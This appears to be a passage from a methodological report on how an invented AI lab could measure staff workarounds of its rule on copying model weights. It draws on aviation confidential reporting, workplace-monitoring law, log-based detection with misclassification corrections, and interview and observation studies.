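Since 1976, the main confidential reporting programme in US aviation, the Aviation Safety Reporting System, has collected information about mistakes from people who could lose their licences for making them. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) funds the programme, but the reports go to NASA, which, unlike the FAA, can't penalise pilots.

A pilot, controller or mechanic sends NASA an account of what happened, with a name and contact details on a separate strip. NASA's analysts read the report and can phone the person with questions. They then date-stamp the strip and return it as proof of filing, and remove identifying details from the account before adding it to a public database. The reports are confidential but not anonymous, since NASA briefly knows who sent them. An anonymous form would make it difficult to ask follow-up questions.

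An FAA regulation forbids the agency from using reports made to NASA's safety reporting programme in enforcement, except for information about accidents and criminal offences, which fall outside the programme. If the FAA learns of a violation in some other way, it can still record the violation, but a pilot who reported it to NASA within ten days can avoid a fine or suspension. This protection from penalties applies only if the violation was inadvertent, did not involve a crime or an accident, and did not raise doubts about the pilot's competence, and if the pilot had no other FAA violation in the previous five years. The programme does not stop an airline from disciplining a pilot over what it has found out for itself.

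If an AI lab copied these terms, the word "inadvertent" would exclude many of the people it most wants to hear from, because most people who use workarounds do so knowingly, even if they mean no harm. The protection from penalties would also need to cover deliberate workarounds, with exceptions for theft, sabotage and other serious cases.

Airlines also run flight-data programmes, which analyse recordings from ordinary flights for problems such as unstable approaches. Typically only a gatekeeper, who is normally a member of the pilots' association, can link a recording to a crew. The gatekeeper can ask the crew what happened without giving their names to management. The FAA receives aggregate data, and in approved programmes it may not use the data against the airline or its employees, except in cases of criminal or deliberate acts. That rule applies only to the FAA, so what an airline may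 do with a pilot's name depends largely on its agreement with its pilots.

If one person at the invented lab accounted for 61 of the 100 workaround sessions, a gatekeeper, someone staff trust who works outside both security and human resources, could ask that person why. The gatekeeper could then pass the explanation to the people who manage storage without giving a name. In a small team, colleagues might still recognise the project from the explanation.

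Voluntary reports can't establish how often something happens, because nobody knows how many people stay silent. NASA therefore commissioned a survey of pilots, the National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service, which conducted telephone interviews with roughly 24,000 airline and private pilots over nearly four years, ending in 2004. Interviewers promised the pilots confidentiality and asked how often they had experienced events such as near-collisions.

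NASA refused to give the Associated Press the results, saying in 2007 that they could damage public confidence in airlines and hurt the airlines' business. After criticism in Congress, it released an edited version on the last day of that year. The survey's terms protected the pilots' identities but did not guarantee that anyone outside NASA would see their answers. NASA also gave confidentiality as a reason for its edits, since detailed answers can sometimes reveal who gave them. A lab can avoid part of this dispute by deciding before the survey which totals it will share with staff, and by what date, even if the totals are embarrassing.

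### What the law limits and protects

US federal law leaves employers considerable freedom to monitor their own systems. The Electronic Communications Privacy Act covers email and internet use, but Stegman and colleagues note that its "ordinary course of business" exception allows monitoring for a legitimate business purpose. Some states also require employers to inform staff. New York requires private employers to give new staff written notice if they monitor email, internet use or phone calls. California's privacy law requires larger businesses to tell employees what categories of personal data they collect, why they collect them, and how long they will keep them or how they will decide how long. Federal labour law also restricts surveillance of staff who are organising or discussing their working conditions together.

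The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is stricter. Stegman and colleagues suggest that it arguably permits data collection for cybersecurity, but an employer with a legal basis must still specify its purposes, collect only the data they require, and keep identifiable records no longer than necessary. If a European lab asked staff about workarounds to improve a rule, it could not simply reuse their answers in disciplinary hearings. In Germany, employers with a works council, an elected body that represents staff, must also obtain its agreement before introducing technology that can monitor employees' behaviour.

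In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Romania had failed to protect an engineer's private life. His employer had dismissed him after reading messages, some of them intimate, that he sent from a work messaging account. The court said that national courts should consider whether an employee knew about the monitoring beforehand, how far it intruded, whether the employer had legitimate reasons, and whether a less intrusive method would have worked. An employee could know that personal use was against the rules without knowing that the employer would read the messages.

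California's SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. Their employer may not retaliate if they have reasonable cause to believe there is a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law and report it to the authorities or to certain people inside the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for such reports. A broader California law protects all employees who report suspected violations of the law. In the EU, the Whistleblower Directive protects people who report breaches of EU law in specified areas, including data protection and network security.

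OpenAI has a Raising Concerns Policy that prohibits retaliation, according to AIWI, an organisation that supports AI whistleblowers. But AIWI also says that whistleblowers complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission in July 2024 that the company's non-disclosure agreements violated federal protections. In June 2026 a former engineer at the AI company xAI alleged that it had fired him for warning about safety, according to Daily Journal's *Former xAI engineer alleges retaliation over AI safety warnings* (2026). In October twenty Democrats in the US House of Representatives asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to protect the company's whistleblowers (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*), but their request has no legal force.

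These protections were mainly written for people who report an employer's wrongdoing. An engineer who tells an interviewer, "I copied the checkpoint to our team drive because we'd waited three weeks for storage", is admitting to breaking the lab's own rule, and whistleblower law will often give them little protection. Privacy law may limit how the lab uses the admission in Europe, but much less so in the United States. The engineer therefore depends heavily on the lab's own terms. If the lab puts these terms in a written policy or an agreement with staff representatives, a new manager will find it harder to abandon them when the first results come in.

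## Counting workarounds from logs and discovery tools

Once the invented lab has settled its terms with staff, it can start with the data its systems already collect. The security team has to infer workarounds from sign-ins, file copies and network connections, and it will flag some sessions that broke no rule and miss some that did. When only 0.5 per cent of sessions involve a workaround, even a low false-alarm rate can produce more false flags than correct ones.

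### What each source records

Sign-in logs record the account, the time and usually the device or network address of each connection. Access logs add what the account did once connected, such as reading a particular checkpoint. With both, the lab can count its sessions and list which accounts read which weights. The logs usually don't show where a file went afterwards, so checking compliance with a rule about copying takes other evidence as well.

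Device records come from software on laptops and servers that logs which programs ran and which files appeared or moved. They are the most direct evidence for the copying rule because they can show where a copy ended up, but an organisation may have fewer of them than it thinks. Bridges, Jannacone and colleagues (2018) interviewed 13 security workers at five organisations for *How do information security workers use host data?*. All the organisations ran antivirus software on their computers, but they generally collected more logs from servers than from workstations, and more from Windows workstations than from Macs or Linux machines. Interviewees still wanted, among other things, records of file renaming, copying and moving, which are the records needed to check a rule on copying weights. An AI lab in 2026 may well collect more than these organisations did, but it should confirm this before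 relying on device records for a count.

A lab should also check how long its records last. Interviewees gave Bridges and colleagues estimates of 300 megabytes to 10 terabytes of device data a day, and some said that cost limited what they could keep. Organisations typically kept data in a searchable database for three to six months. Many then moved it, or planned to move it, to cheaper storage that was harder to search. A lab that waits a year to count its workarounds may find the early records slow and expensive to search.

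Network records list which computers exchanged data, when, and how much. Cloud services keep similar records of downloads and sharing. The lab can use both kinds of record to see whether a large file left the storage that holds its model weights and where it went, even if the receiving computer has no monitoring software.

Researchers can infer which software a computer runs from its network traffic, even though encryption usually hides the content. *Measuring Security Practices* monitored 15,291 laptops and desktops on a university's residential network for six months in 2018. The researchers first ran applications on test machines to learn what traffic each one produced. They built patterns for 68 of them, including operating systems, and looked for those patterns in the residents' traffic. This let them estimate, without asking anyone, how many computers used antivirus software, password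 managers or file-sharing programs. The system discarded the content of each connection after processing it and encrypted the addresses, so the researchers could follow a device for months without easily finding out whose it was.

The same study shows the risk of inferring causes from telemetry. About 4.5 per cent of the computers showed signs of compromise. Among Windows computers, the figure was 7 per cent with antivirus software and 4 per cent without it. Antivirus software is unlikely to cause infections, and the network data alone can't explain the difference. Similarly, if the lab finds more workarounds among engineers with extra security training, the reason may be that those engineers handle weights most often.

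Inventories of connected applications show which outside services can reach the organisation's data. When an employee lets a note-taking app read their work calendar or files, the account system records the permission. A discovery tool is software that searches telemetry, including these records, for devices, applications or accounts the organisation did not approve. A permission doesn't show that the app took any data or that anyone still uses it. Reco, which sells a discovery tool, therefore advises organisations to look first at permissions with at least 60 days of activity, according to SC Media's *Shadow AI surges as 80% of employee AI tools evade IT oversight*.

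Data-loss alerts come closest to a ready-made count of broken rules. The software scans uploads, messages and file transfers for content that the organisation has marked as sensitive, and raises an alert when some of it goes to a forbidden place. But someone has to write the detection rules first, and software that the lab set up to catch customer records may not flag a checkpoint.

### From a raw record to a confirmed workaround

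Suppose an engineer at the lab copies part of a checkpoint to a team drive that isn't on the approved list. The storage system records that the engineer's account read the file. The laptop records a new file on the drive a minute later, and the network equipment records a large transfer between two addresses. The data-loss software raises three alerts because the file was in three pieces. Together, these systems have produced six records of one workaround.

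The lab must first match the three records. The storage log identifies the engineer by account, the device record by laptop and the network record by address, which can change. On the university network, a device typically received an address for 15 minutes at a time, so the researchers used a log of these assignments to work out which device had been using each address. The lab would need a similar log and synchronized clocks. Several of the people Bridges and colleagues interviewed did this kind of matching by hand. One said it would save four hours a week if a certain type of alert arrived with the relevant network data attached.

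Even careful matching leaves some odd cases. In the university study, 340 devices appeared to install both Windows and Mac updates. The researchers classed them as Windows computers because they had strong evidence that other devices were sharing their connections. They also found that many apparent Internet Explorer users were using a chat application or a security product that identified itself as that browser. They checked a random sample of devices by hand for each of their rules for identifying operating systems, and the lab should do the same for its matching rules.

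The team then removes duplicates by counting sessions rather than records. The six records become one flagged session, and the count would still be one if the engineer had copied three checkpoints before logging out. Without this step, the count would depend on how many pieces each file was split into.

Next, it checks the flagged sessions against the exceptions register and the storage list as they stood on the day of each copy. If it used today's list, it would wrongly treat an older copy as allowed when the lab approved the drive only last week.

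A person then reviews what is left. Suppose the quarter's telemetry produces 500 alerts at the invented lab. Matching and removing duplicates reduces them to 140 sessions, and the register and storage list clear 50 of those. Reviewers confirm 60 of the remaining 90 as workarounds. The other 30 are things like automatic backups, or files that are named like checkpoints but contain no weights. Where the records don't settle a case, the gatekeeper can ask the engineer.

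Ninety reviews in three months is manageable only because the automatic steps came first. At the organisations in the 2018 interviews, between five and nine analysts worked full time on alerts. Three interviewees complained about warnings of weaknesses that the computer didn't have or couldn't have, and one of them estimated that automatically discarding these warnings would remove 90 per cent of the workload.

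### Gaps in the records

Some workarounds never reach the reviewers. A device that the lab doesn't manage may send it no device records. Some of the security workers Bridges and colleagues interviewed had this problem on a large scale because their organisations did not own the computers on their networks. When people share an account, the lab can count the session correctly but attribute it to the wrong person, as with the newcomer who worked for months on colleagues' logins. Logs can also be missing because nobody switched them on, a collector failed or they expired. If someone uses permitted access for a forbidden purpose, the records will be accurate but won't show the purpose.

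When logs contain no record of an action, it is easy to assume wrongly that the action didn't happen. The equipment in the university study filtered out traffic from large content-delivery services before the researchers received it. Operating-system updates travel over such services, so the researchers had to infer updates from version numbers in other traffic. They saw at least one update for 84 per cent of the Windows computers but for only 2,113 of 7,268 Macs (29.1 per cent). Mac owners may have been slow to update, as the researchers believed, but some updates may also have left no sign in the traffic the researchers received.

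The lab can measure some of the gaps in its logs. If 1,000 of its 20,000 sessions have no matching device record, it should give the workaround rate for the other 19,000 and report the 1,000 as unmeasured. Counting them as compliant would make the rate fall whenever logging got worse.

In other cases, a detection system records evidence of a problem but never flags it. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied the automatic quality check on an AI agent that takes food and drink orders. In a batch of 100 test conversations, the check flagged none, while human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. The check missed defects mostly because it ignored notes written by an AI model that graded the conversations. In a set of 220 conversations, the model noted a suspected bug in 125, but the check reacted only when the agent stopped responding or broke one of a few fixed rules. A lab whose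 detector reports no workarounds for a whole quarter should find out whether the detector can report one.

### Correcting for the detector's errors

The lab needs two numbers to describe how well its detector works. Sensitivity is the proportion of real workarounds that it detects, and specificity is the proportion of compliant sessions that it correctly leaves unflagged. In the invented example, sensitivity is 60 per cent and specificity is 99.85 per cent, so the quarter looks like this:

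| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workaround | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| No workaround | 30 | 19,870 | 19,900 |
| Total | 90 | 19,910 | 20,000 |

Before anyone reviews the flags, the team knows only the bottom row. The count of 90 flagged sessions is close to the true 100 only because the 30 false alarms nearly offset the 40 misses. On a list of the flagged sessions, a third of the entries would name someone who had not used a workaround in that session.

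Epidemiologists have the same problem when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test, and since 1978 they have had a formula for it, the Rogan-Gladen estimator. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, derive it in a few lines. Flags come from two groups, the real cases that the test catches and the others that it flags by mistake:

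flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The lab's flagged rate is 90 ÷ 20,000, or 0.45 per cent. The formula gives (0.0045 + 0.9985 − 1) ÷ (0.60 + 0.9985 − 1) = 0.003 ÷ 0.5985, which is about 0.5 per cent, or 100 sessions.

The result depends on a specificity that the lab can hardly know so precisely. If specificity were 99.55 per cent instead of 99.85, the top of the fraction would be zero and so would the estimate, because the detector would produce about 90 flags even if everyone followed the rule. At 99.5 per cent the estimate would be minus 17 sessions, and at 100 per cent it would be 150. To tell 99.85 from 99.55, the team would have to run the detector on sessions it already knows to be compliant. In 1,000 of those, it should expect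 one or two false alarms at 99.85 per cent and four or five at 99.55. Chance could easily hide this difference, so the team would need several thousand sessions.

Edwards and colleagues give a real example with the same weakness. In an East African study, 12 of 225 pregnant women and girls (5.3 per cent) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. Another study had estimated the test's sensitivity at 94.1 per cent and its specificity at 96.9 per cent, and applying the formula with these figures lowered the estimated prevalence to 2.4 per cent. But the specificity estimate was based on only 32 people without HIV, one of whom tested positive. The corrected prevalence had a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, so a 95 per cent interval would run from below zero to almost 10 per cent.

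False alarms matter much less when the thing being counted is common. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) used the formula to estimate what share of "skills" (add-ons for AI agents) contained security vulnerabilities. Its detector flagged 26.1 per cent of them and had a specificity of 94.2 per cent, and the formula raised the estimate only to 26.5 per cent. At the invented lab, a detector with that specificity would raise about 1,150 false alarms in a quarter with 100 real workarounds.

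Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos (2020), in *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies*, criticize the formula because it often gives negative estimates and treats sensitivity and specificity as known exactly, which they never are. The usual fix is to replace a negative estimate with zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which applies the formula to the similarity of comments by different reviewers of scientific papers, does this whenever the flagged rate is lower than the expected rate of false alarms. At a lab, such a zero could be badly misread as showing that nobody used a workaround, when it means only that false alarms alone could account for all the flags.

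Replacing negative estimates with zero also raises the average estimate. In simulations for *Estimating SARS-CoV-2 Seroprevalence* (2021), this was the main reason the formula overestimated the infection rate when at most 5 per cent of people had been infected and specificity was 95 per cent or lower. With a true rate of 1 per cent, twice the lab's, and a specificity of 99 per cent, the 95 per cent confidence intervals contained the true rate in only 90 or 91 per cent of simulations for some values of sensitivity.

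The lab can avoid most of this because it can check every positive, unlike an epidemiologist with thousands of blood samples. Once reviewers have removed the 30 false alarms, the estimate no longer depends on specificity. The detector finds 60 per cent of workarounds, so from the 60 confirmed cases the lab estimates a total of 60 ÷ 0.6 = 100. Reviewers also make mistakes, but these have a limited effect. If they wrongly confirmed six of the 30 false alarms, the estimate would be 110.

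### Testing the detector with planted events

The estimate still depends on the 60 per cent, and the lab can't work out that figure from flagged sessions because they don't include the misses. The lab can create harmless events and count how many the detector finds. Volunteers could copy dummy checkpoints, filled with random numbers, to internal drives that aren't on the approved list. One person outside the review team would keep a record of these events, so that the reviewers treat them like any others and the test covers their work too. Incident responders should be able to reach that person before they escalate a case. Staff should know that the lab runs such tests, or they may see them as traps. Afterwards, the team removes the planted sessions from both the flagged total and the 20,000.

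One analyst in the 2018 interviews had used a similar idea, infecting virtual machines with malware samples to compare how well antivirus products detected them before the organisation chose one.

If the detector and reviewers catch 30 of 50 planted events, the detection rate is 60 per cent, but with so few events the 95 per cent interval runs from about 46 to 72 per cent. Dividing 60 confirmed workarounds by each end of that interval gives an estimated total of between 83 and 130 sessions. With 120 of 200 planted events caught, the range would narrow to between 90 and 113. Both ranges are slightly too narrow, because the number of real workarounds the detector caught this quarter also depends partly on chance.

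A bigger worry is that planted events may be easier to catch than real ones. The people who design them know the rule and tend to break it in the most obvious way. They probably use managed laptops with working logs, do everything in one session and choose files that look exactly like checkpoints. Real workarounds happen in the middle of other work, and some are kinds the designers never thought of. If the detector catches 60 per cent of planted events but only 40 per cent of real ones, 60 confirmed cases mean about 150 workarounds, not the 100 estimated from the planted events. Adding more planted events of the same sort would make the estimate look more precise without correcting the error.

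Edwards and colleagues consider the lack of suitable information about sensitivity and specificity perhaps the largest barrier to using the formula, since the figures have to carry over from test cases to real ones. In the ordering agent's case, Zhang and colleagues found that the automatic grading was better at catching problems visible in a single reply, such as an answer in the wrong language, than problems that emerged only by comparing several parts of a conversation. Testing it only with single bad replies would therefore have greatly overestimated its sensitivity to problems in real conversations. The lab would make the same mistake if it planted only events that appear complete in one log, because many real events can be found only by matching two or three logs.

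The lab can make its tests more realistic by copying the circumstances of workarounds it has already confirmed or heard about in interviews, and by spreading the tests over different teams, devices and times of day. It should also report sensitivity separately for each kind of event.

Security workers occasionally find real misses in other ways. Those in the 2018 study mostly found them when two tools disagreed or when they were investigating something else. Some also ran new detection rules on old data, in one case from the previous 90 days. The lab could rerun its detector on old data each time it improves the detector, and use the extra cases to revise earlier counts.

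It could also review a random sample of unflagged sessions, with the advantage that any workarounds in the sample are real. But with 40 misses among 19,910 unflagged sessions, a sample of 1,000 would contain two on average and would have about a one-in-seven chance of containing none. Random sampling is therefore a good way to discover that a detector is missing a great deal, but it measures sensitivity poorly when workarounds are this rare.

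None of this directly gives the share of people who use workarounds. A sensitivity of 60 per cent applies to sessions, and someone with several workarounds has several chances of being detected. Suppose each workaround has an independent 60 per cent chance of detection. If 20 people had two workarounds each and another 20 had three, the detector would find about 36 of the 40 people, and dividing by 0.6 would give a false total of 60. If 39 people had one each and one person had 61, it would find about 24 people, and dividing by 0.6 would give the correct total of 40. The lab has to check how the confirmed cases are spread among people before it can correct the count of people. Zhang and colleagues had a similar problem and declined to merge their own detection rates, because they had counted recurring patterns in one batch and individual defects in another.

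### Telemetry on unapproved AI tools

The largest recent collections of workplace telemetry cover staff who use AI tools their employer hasn't approved, or who use approved tools through personal accounts. Security companies publish most of the figures, using data from their own customers. These companies sell products that find or block such tools, so they have a reason to make the problem look large, and their customers aren't a random sample of employers. The figures are still useful if readers check closely what each company counted.

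Netskope, which sells cloud security, analysed anonymised data from its platform for October 2024 to October 2025. It found that 47 per cent of people who used generative AI applications did so through personal accounts, down from 78 per cent a year earlier. Over the same year, the share using accounts managed by their organisation rose from 25 to 62 per cent. Because 9 per cent of users had both kinds of account, subtracting 62 from 100 would understate the share using personal accounts.

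Akamai's *Enterprise AI Usage Risk Report 2026* (2026) found that 47.11 per cent of AI conversations took place under personal identities, using data from LayerX, a security company that Akamai recently bought. Its near match with the previous figure is a coincidence, because that figure is a share of people, not conversations, and a few people have most of the conversations. The average user in the LayerX data had 36, while the top 5 per cent had at least 144 each. Akamai also found that 14.4 per cent of conversations under corporate email addresses used a personal licence. A discovery tool that checked only the email address would have classed all of those as company accounts.

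Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) gives a higher figure, reporting that 67 per cent of people using AI services on corporate devices did so through non-corporate accounts, only slightly fewer than the year before. Verizon collects data from almost a hundred contributors, and Cybersensus' *The Report That Keeps Moving the Same Direction* attributes this figure to Keep Aware, which sells browser security. Netskope and Verizon cover nearly the same months, but their figures differ by 20 percentage points, and they disagree on whether the practice is falling quickly. Different customers and different ways of observing them could easily explain this. An AI lab shouldn't use either figure as an estimate of what its own staff do.

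Verizon also found that 45 per cent of employees were regular users of AI, "authorized or not", on their corporate devices, up from 15 per cent. On its website, LayerX reported this as a rise in the use of unauthorised tools from 15 to 45 per cent of the workforce, although most of those employees may have been using tools their employer had paid for. The figure also depends on how "regular" is defined. In LayerX's own data, about 18 per cent of employees used AI in a given week and about 41 per cent in a given quarter.

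Muncaster (2026) reported in *Four in Five AI Tools Run with No IT Oversight, Research Finds* that the company Reco analysed telemetry from large enterprises and concluded that 80 per cent of AI tools had no oversight from the IT department. By contrast, SC Media reported that 79 per cent of all online business applications were authorised. The gap may be partly because Reco counted browser extensions and the small programs that connect AI agents to files and other services as AI tools.

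Unapproved tools can make up a large share of an organisation's tools even when few people use them. In the LayerX data, an average of more than 20 per cent of an organisation's staff used each of the top four AI applications, but under 5 per cent used any given application ranked below tenth, and almost nobody used the thirtieth. If an employer had approved only the six most popular of 30 tools, 80 per cent of its tools would be unapproved, but most use would be of approved ones. Reco also estimated that smaller companies had 414 unapproved AI tools for every 1,000 employees. That figure isn't the share of employees who used one, since one employee could use a dozen. A tool that nobody has approved is a workaround only if a rule required approval.

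Data-loss alerts come closer to counting broken rules. Verizon examined 858,440 alerts involving AI tools and found that people submitted source code most often. Research and technical documentation appeared in 3.2 per cent of policy violations. At the average organisation in Netskope's data, about 3 per cent of AI users committed 223 violations a month in total, twice as many as a year earlier.

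But half of the organisations had no enforceable data-protection policy for AI applications, so their software had nothing to compare uploads with. Netskope concludes that the doubling is probably an underestimate. It also found that the top quarter of organisations averaged 2,100 violations a month, which could mean that their staff were more careless or that their software checked more of their activity. Similarly, if the invented lab added weights to its data-loss rules halfway through the year, its count would probably rise even if its engineers behaved as before.

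## Interviews and workplace observation

The invented lab's device records might show that an engineer copied part of a checkpoint to an unlisted team drive on a Thursday evening, but not why. In an interview, the engineer could explain that an evaluation was due the next morning, that the team had waited three weeks for approved storage, and that everyone on the team uses the drive when this happens. That habit would probably account for other copies too.

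Interviews can also uncover workarounds that nobody thought to look for. Someone has to imagine an act before writing a detection rule for it, but an employee can reveal it just by describing an ordinary month. In one of the 118 interviews that Kirlappos and colleagues analysed, an employee had let a colleague go through their email while they were away from work, because the team needed information that was arriving there. Twelve people kept their own copies of files they were working on because they had problems connecting to the company network. Searching the logs for unapproved software would not have revealed either practice.

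### What 118 employees described

The researchers recruited employees through the company's email newsletter. The chief information security officer encouraged staff to take part and assured them that nobody would identify them or follow up on what they said. The first 120 people to respond got an appointment. They worked in the US or the UK, in departments ranging from network maintenance to finance, and none ranked above middle management.

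Three interviewers spoke to participants one at a time, in person or by phone, for about 50 minutes each, and paid them each the equivalent of $40 afterwards. A consent form explained that the company would receive only aggregated results and that participants could stop at any time.

The interviewers asked employees what they knew about the company's security policies and what it was like to work with the policies. According to Kirlappos's doctoral thesis (2016), they asked about insecure behaviour only after the employee had brought it up. If someone complained about a slow memory stick, for example, the interviewer could ask how this affected their work and what they did about it.

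The researchers then coded the transcripts by attaching short labels to passages so that they could find and compare similar ones. All three authors coded the same ten interviews and agreed on a list of codes, which one of them then used to analyse the full set.

Forty-seven people said security slowed their work. Fifty-three said that a security mechanism had blocked a task, and 43 said they had responded with practices the company did not prescribe. One of them had learned from others how to receive attachments that the email filter would otherwise block. Thirty-seven people wrote down passwords for accounts they rarely used, and 13 described staff using colleagues' accounts.

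The figure of 43 out of 118, or 36 per cent, is not a reliable estimate of the share of the company's staff who bypassed controls, because the participants volunteered. People annoyed by security may have been keener to talk, and people with something to hide less keen, so nobody can tell whether 36 per cent is too high or too low. The thesis says the newsletter went to a random sample of employees in each department, while the paper says it went to everyone. Even a random mailing list would not have solved the problem, because employees still chose whether to reply.

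Employees may have used practices they didn't mention. The interviewers did not ask everyone whether they wrote passwords down, so some of the other 81 people may have done so too. Avoiding such questions probably made people more willing to talk, but it made the counts harder to interpret. The count of 43 also leaves out some workarounds, because Kirlappos and colleagues counted written passwords and borrowed accounts separately. These groups can overlap, so adding the counts could include some people twice.

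Kirlappos and colleagues treat the counts as indicating how common each behaviour was. It is safer to treat them as minimums, because if the 43 people told the truth, at least 43 employees had used such practices.

The interviews are better evidence of how obstacles lead to workarounds, particularly because the researchers found the same pattern at a second company, where they conducted 82 interviews. The official way of sharing files there was slow to set up, so employees used outside services and tried to limit access to the people who needed the files.

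### Asking about other people

Alromaih, Flechais and Chalhoub asked about workarounds more openly in *Beyond the Office Walls* (2024). They interviewed 20 people with different employers. Eleven worked entirely remotely, and nine split their time between remote work and the office. They recruited participants through LinkedIn, X and personal referrals, and did not pay them.

Interviews averaged 52 minutes and moved from general questions about the person's job to specific ones about security. In a pilot with three colleagues, the researchers identified questions that people might be afraid to answer honestly. They reworded these so participants could answer from someone else's point of view, for example by asking why somebody might not follow a policy.

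One participant said that anyone who needs to print a restricted document has to send it to their personal email first. This answer reveals a workaround and the obstacle behind it, but not whether the participant has used it. Indirect questions are therefore good for discovering what kinds of workaround exist, but they are a poor way to count the people who use them, because five members of a team might all be describing the same colleague.

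Another participant, a developer, only occasionally used the employer's VPN, an encrypted connection to its network, because it was slow and the developer believed the employer was using it to monitor staff. An employer that saw only the missing connections might respond with more monitoring, which could make the developer even less willing to use it.

Alromaih and colleagues did not compare participants' accounts with their employers' written policies, and they acknowledge that some participants may have misunderstood the rules. Some of the reported breaches may therefore not have broken any rule.

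### Running interviews at the lab

University researchers led both studies. *Teaching and Learning Ethnography for Software Engineering Contexts* (2024), a guide to studying software teams at work, warns that trust depends on whose side staff think a researcher is on. The lab could bring in outside researchers under a confidentiality agreement, or train someone from a department that has no say over pay or discipline. The interviewer needs to know enough about checkpoints to follow the conversation, but doesn't need access to the weights. Kirlappos's team wrote its questions with the companies' security managers so that the questions matched the real rules, then tried them out on employees before using them.

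The lab should choose interviewees for variety rather than at random, because 20 interviews are too few to estimate a rate. A random 20 of the 400 people would include, on average, only two of the 40 who used a workaround that quarter, and there is about a one-in-nine chance that it would include none. The lab could interview people from teams that wait a long time for storage and teams that don't, new and long-serving staff, remote workers, managers, and someone from the help desk who hears about other people's problems.

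The security team should not pick the interviewees. *From Compliance to Impact* (Haney and Lutters, 2023) studied a security awareness programme at a US government agency, where the programme's team chose the nine employees to be interviewed. All nine had worked there for at least 11 years, so none could have described recently joining the agency and waiting for an account.

Each interview should begin with the lab's terms on confidentiality and discipline, and then turn to the person's work. If the first question is about the copying rule, the researcher will probably try to remember what the rule says and give the correct answer. Debono, Greenfield and colleagues (2025), in *I know I shouldn't but …*, began by asking Australian nurses to explain how their ward's medication system worked, and their question guide mentions workarounds only in its seventh question. For a researcher with weight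 access, the questions might be:

- Tell me about the last time you needed a checkpoint. What were you trying to do?
- Can you take me through it, from finding the checkpoint to finishing the job?
- Where did you have to wait or ask someone for help?
- What did you do in the meantime?
- What do people on your team usually do when approved storage is full?
- What would you tell a new colleague about moving checkpoints that isn't in the documentation?
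- What do you think the copying rule requires, and where is it unclear?
- What would have made the job easier to do within the rule?

The fifth question is indirect, and the sixth may reveal workarounds that staff teach one another as normal practice. The interviewer should follow up on anything the researcher mentions, but shouldn't ask whether they have used a workaround they haven't mentioned.

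If the researcher says, "We'd waited three weeks, so I put it on the team drive", coders could label the passage "slow storage approval" and "unlisted drive". They should also record whether the speaker used the workaround, saw it or only heard about it, so that rumours aren't counted as admissions.

Two people should code some of the same transcripts independently, to test whether the codes are clear. The usual measure of their agreement is Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by chance:

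kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two coders agree on 94 per cent of passages and would agree on 60 per cent by chance, kappa is 0.34 ÷ 0.40, or 0.85. Alromaih and colleagues, who used 217 codes, reported an average kappa of 0.85. Correcting for chance matters most for rare codes. If a label fits only 5 per cent of passages, a coder who never uses it will agree with a perfect coder 95 per cent of the time, but kappa will be zero.

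Researchers often stop when new interviews no longer produce new codes, which they call saturation. Alromaih and colleagues stopped at 20 because the last few interviews had added nothing significant. This is a reasonable way to judge whether the main obstacles are known, but it can easily miss rare practices. Even if one person in ten still had something new to say, three interviews in a row would produce nothing new 73 per cent of the time, and ten in a row 35 per cent of the time. The lab could plan for 20 interviews, then continue until perhaps five in a row add nothing and it has covered every type of team.

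### Watching people work

Some people won't describe their workarounds, and others no longer notice them. *Exploring Workarounds Related to Electronic Health Record System Usage*, a plan for a hospital study, therefore has researchers watch staff before interviewing them.

Debono and colleagues observed all or part of 91 shifts on six wards in two hospitals. They first mapped the official steps for giving medicines, using policy documents, training sessions and advice from the people who had introduced the system. During 61 of the observations, a researcher followed a nurse, compared the nurse's actions with the map and noted any steps left out. The researchers then asked about the differences to determine which were workarounds.

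In interviews, some nurses denied using or tolerating workarounds, although the researchers routinely saw workarounds on the wards. Many nurses associated them both with experts who put patients first and with breaking rules and putting people at risk. An engineer who is proud of always meeting deadlines might have similarly mixed feelings about using an unlisted drive.

Interviews can also reveal workarounds that observers miss. *Persisting workarounds in Electronic Health Record System use* identified 11 workarounds at a Dutch hospital, but the researchers saw only four of them in use and learned of the other seven from interviews. They had watched six people for less than seven hours in total, so they could easily have missed anything uncommon. In four of the interviews, they began with what they had seen the person do and asked why.

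An observer would be much less likely to see a workaround by chance in the lab than in a hospital. Van der Veen and colleagues observed at least one workaround in most drug administrations, but only 0.5 per cent of the lab's sessions involve one, so an observer would have to watch an average of 200 random sessions to see one. It would be better to observe work where obstacles are likely, such as moving checkpoints at the end of a training run.

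Researchers have observed technical staff by working alongside them. For *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), two doctoral students trained as junior analysts in a security operations centre, which monitors an organisation's systems for attacks, and worked regular shifts there. According to the study, this made them part of the team and earned its trust. For *An Ethnographic Understanding of Software (In)Security and a Co-Creation Model*, two doctoral students spent a year and a half inside a software company. An AI lab might hesitate to give outsiders that much access, but an observer without an account on its systems can still learn a lot by sitting beside an engineer.

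With remote staff, the observer may have to rely on screen sharing. *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (2026) describes doing this with a fully remote security team, using video meetings and text messages, without the chance conversations of an office. Staff can also choose what to share, so the lab should treat such sessions more like interviews with a demonstration.

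Researchers can check compliance with some rules by inspecting equipment instead of watching people. In *Locked the Car, Why Not the Computer*, an assessor checked unoccupied computers on the wards of an English hospital. If one was unlocked, the assessor waited three minutes for its user to return before recording it. The researchers also interviewed 13 junior doctors about what stopped them from locking their screens. The lab could similarly check a sample of unlisted drives for checkpoints and then ask the teams that use those drives what they need.

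### How an observer changes the work

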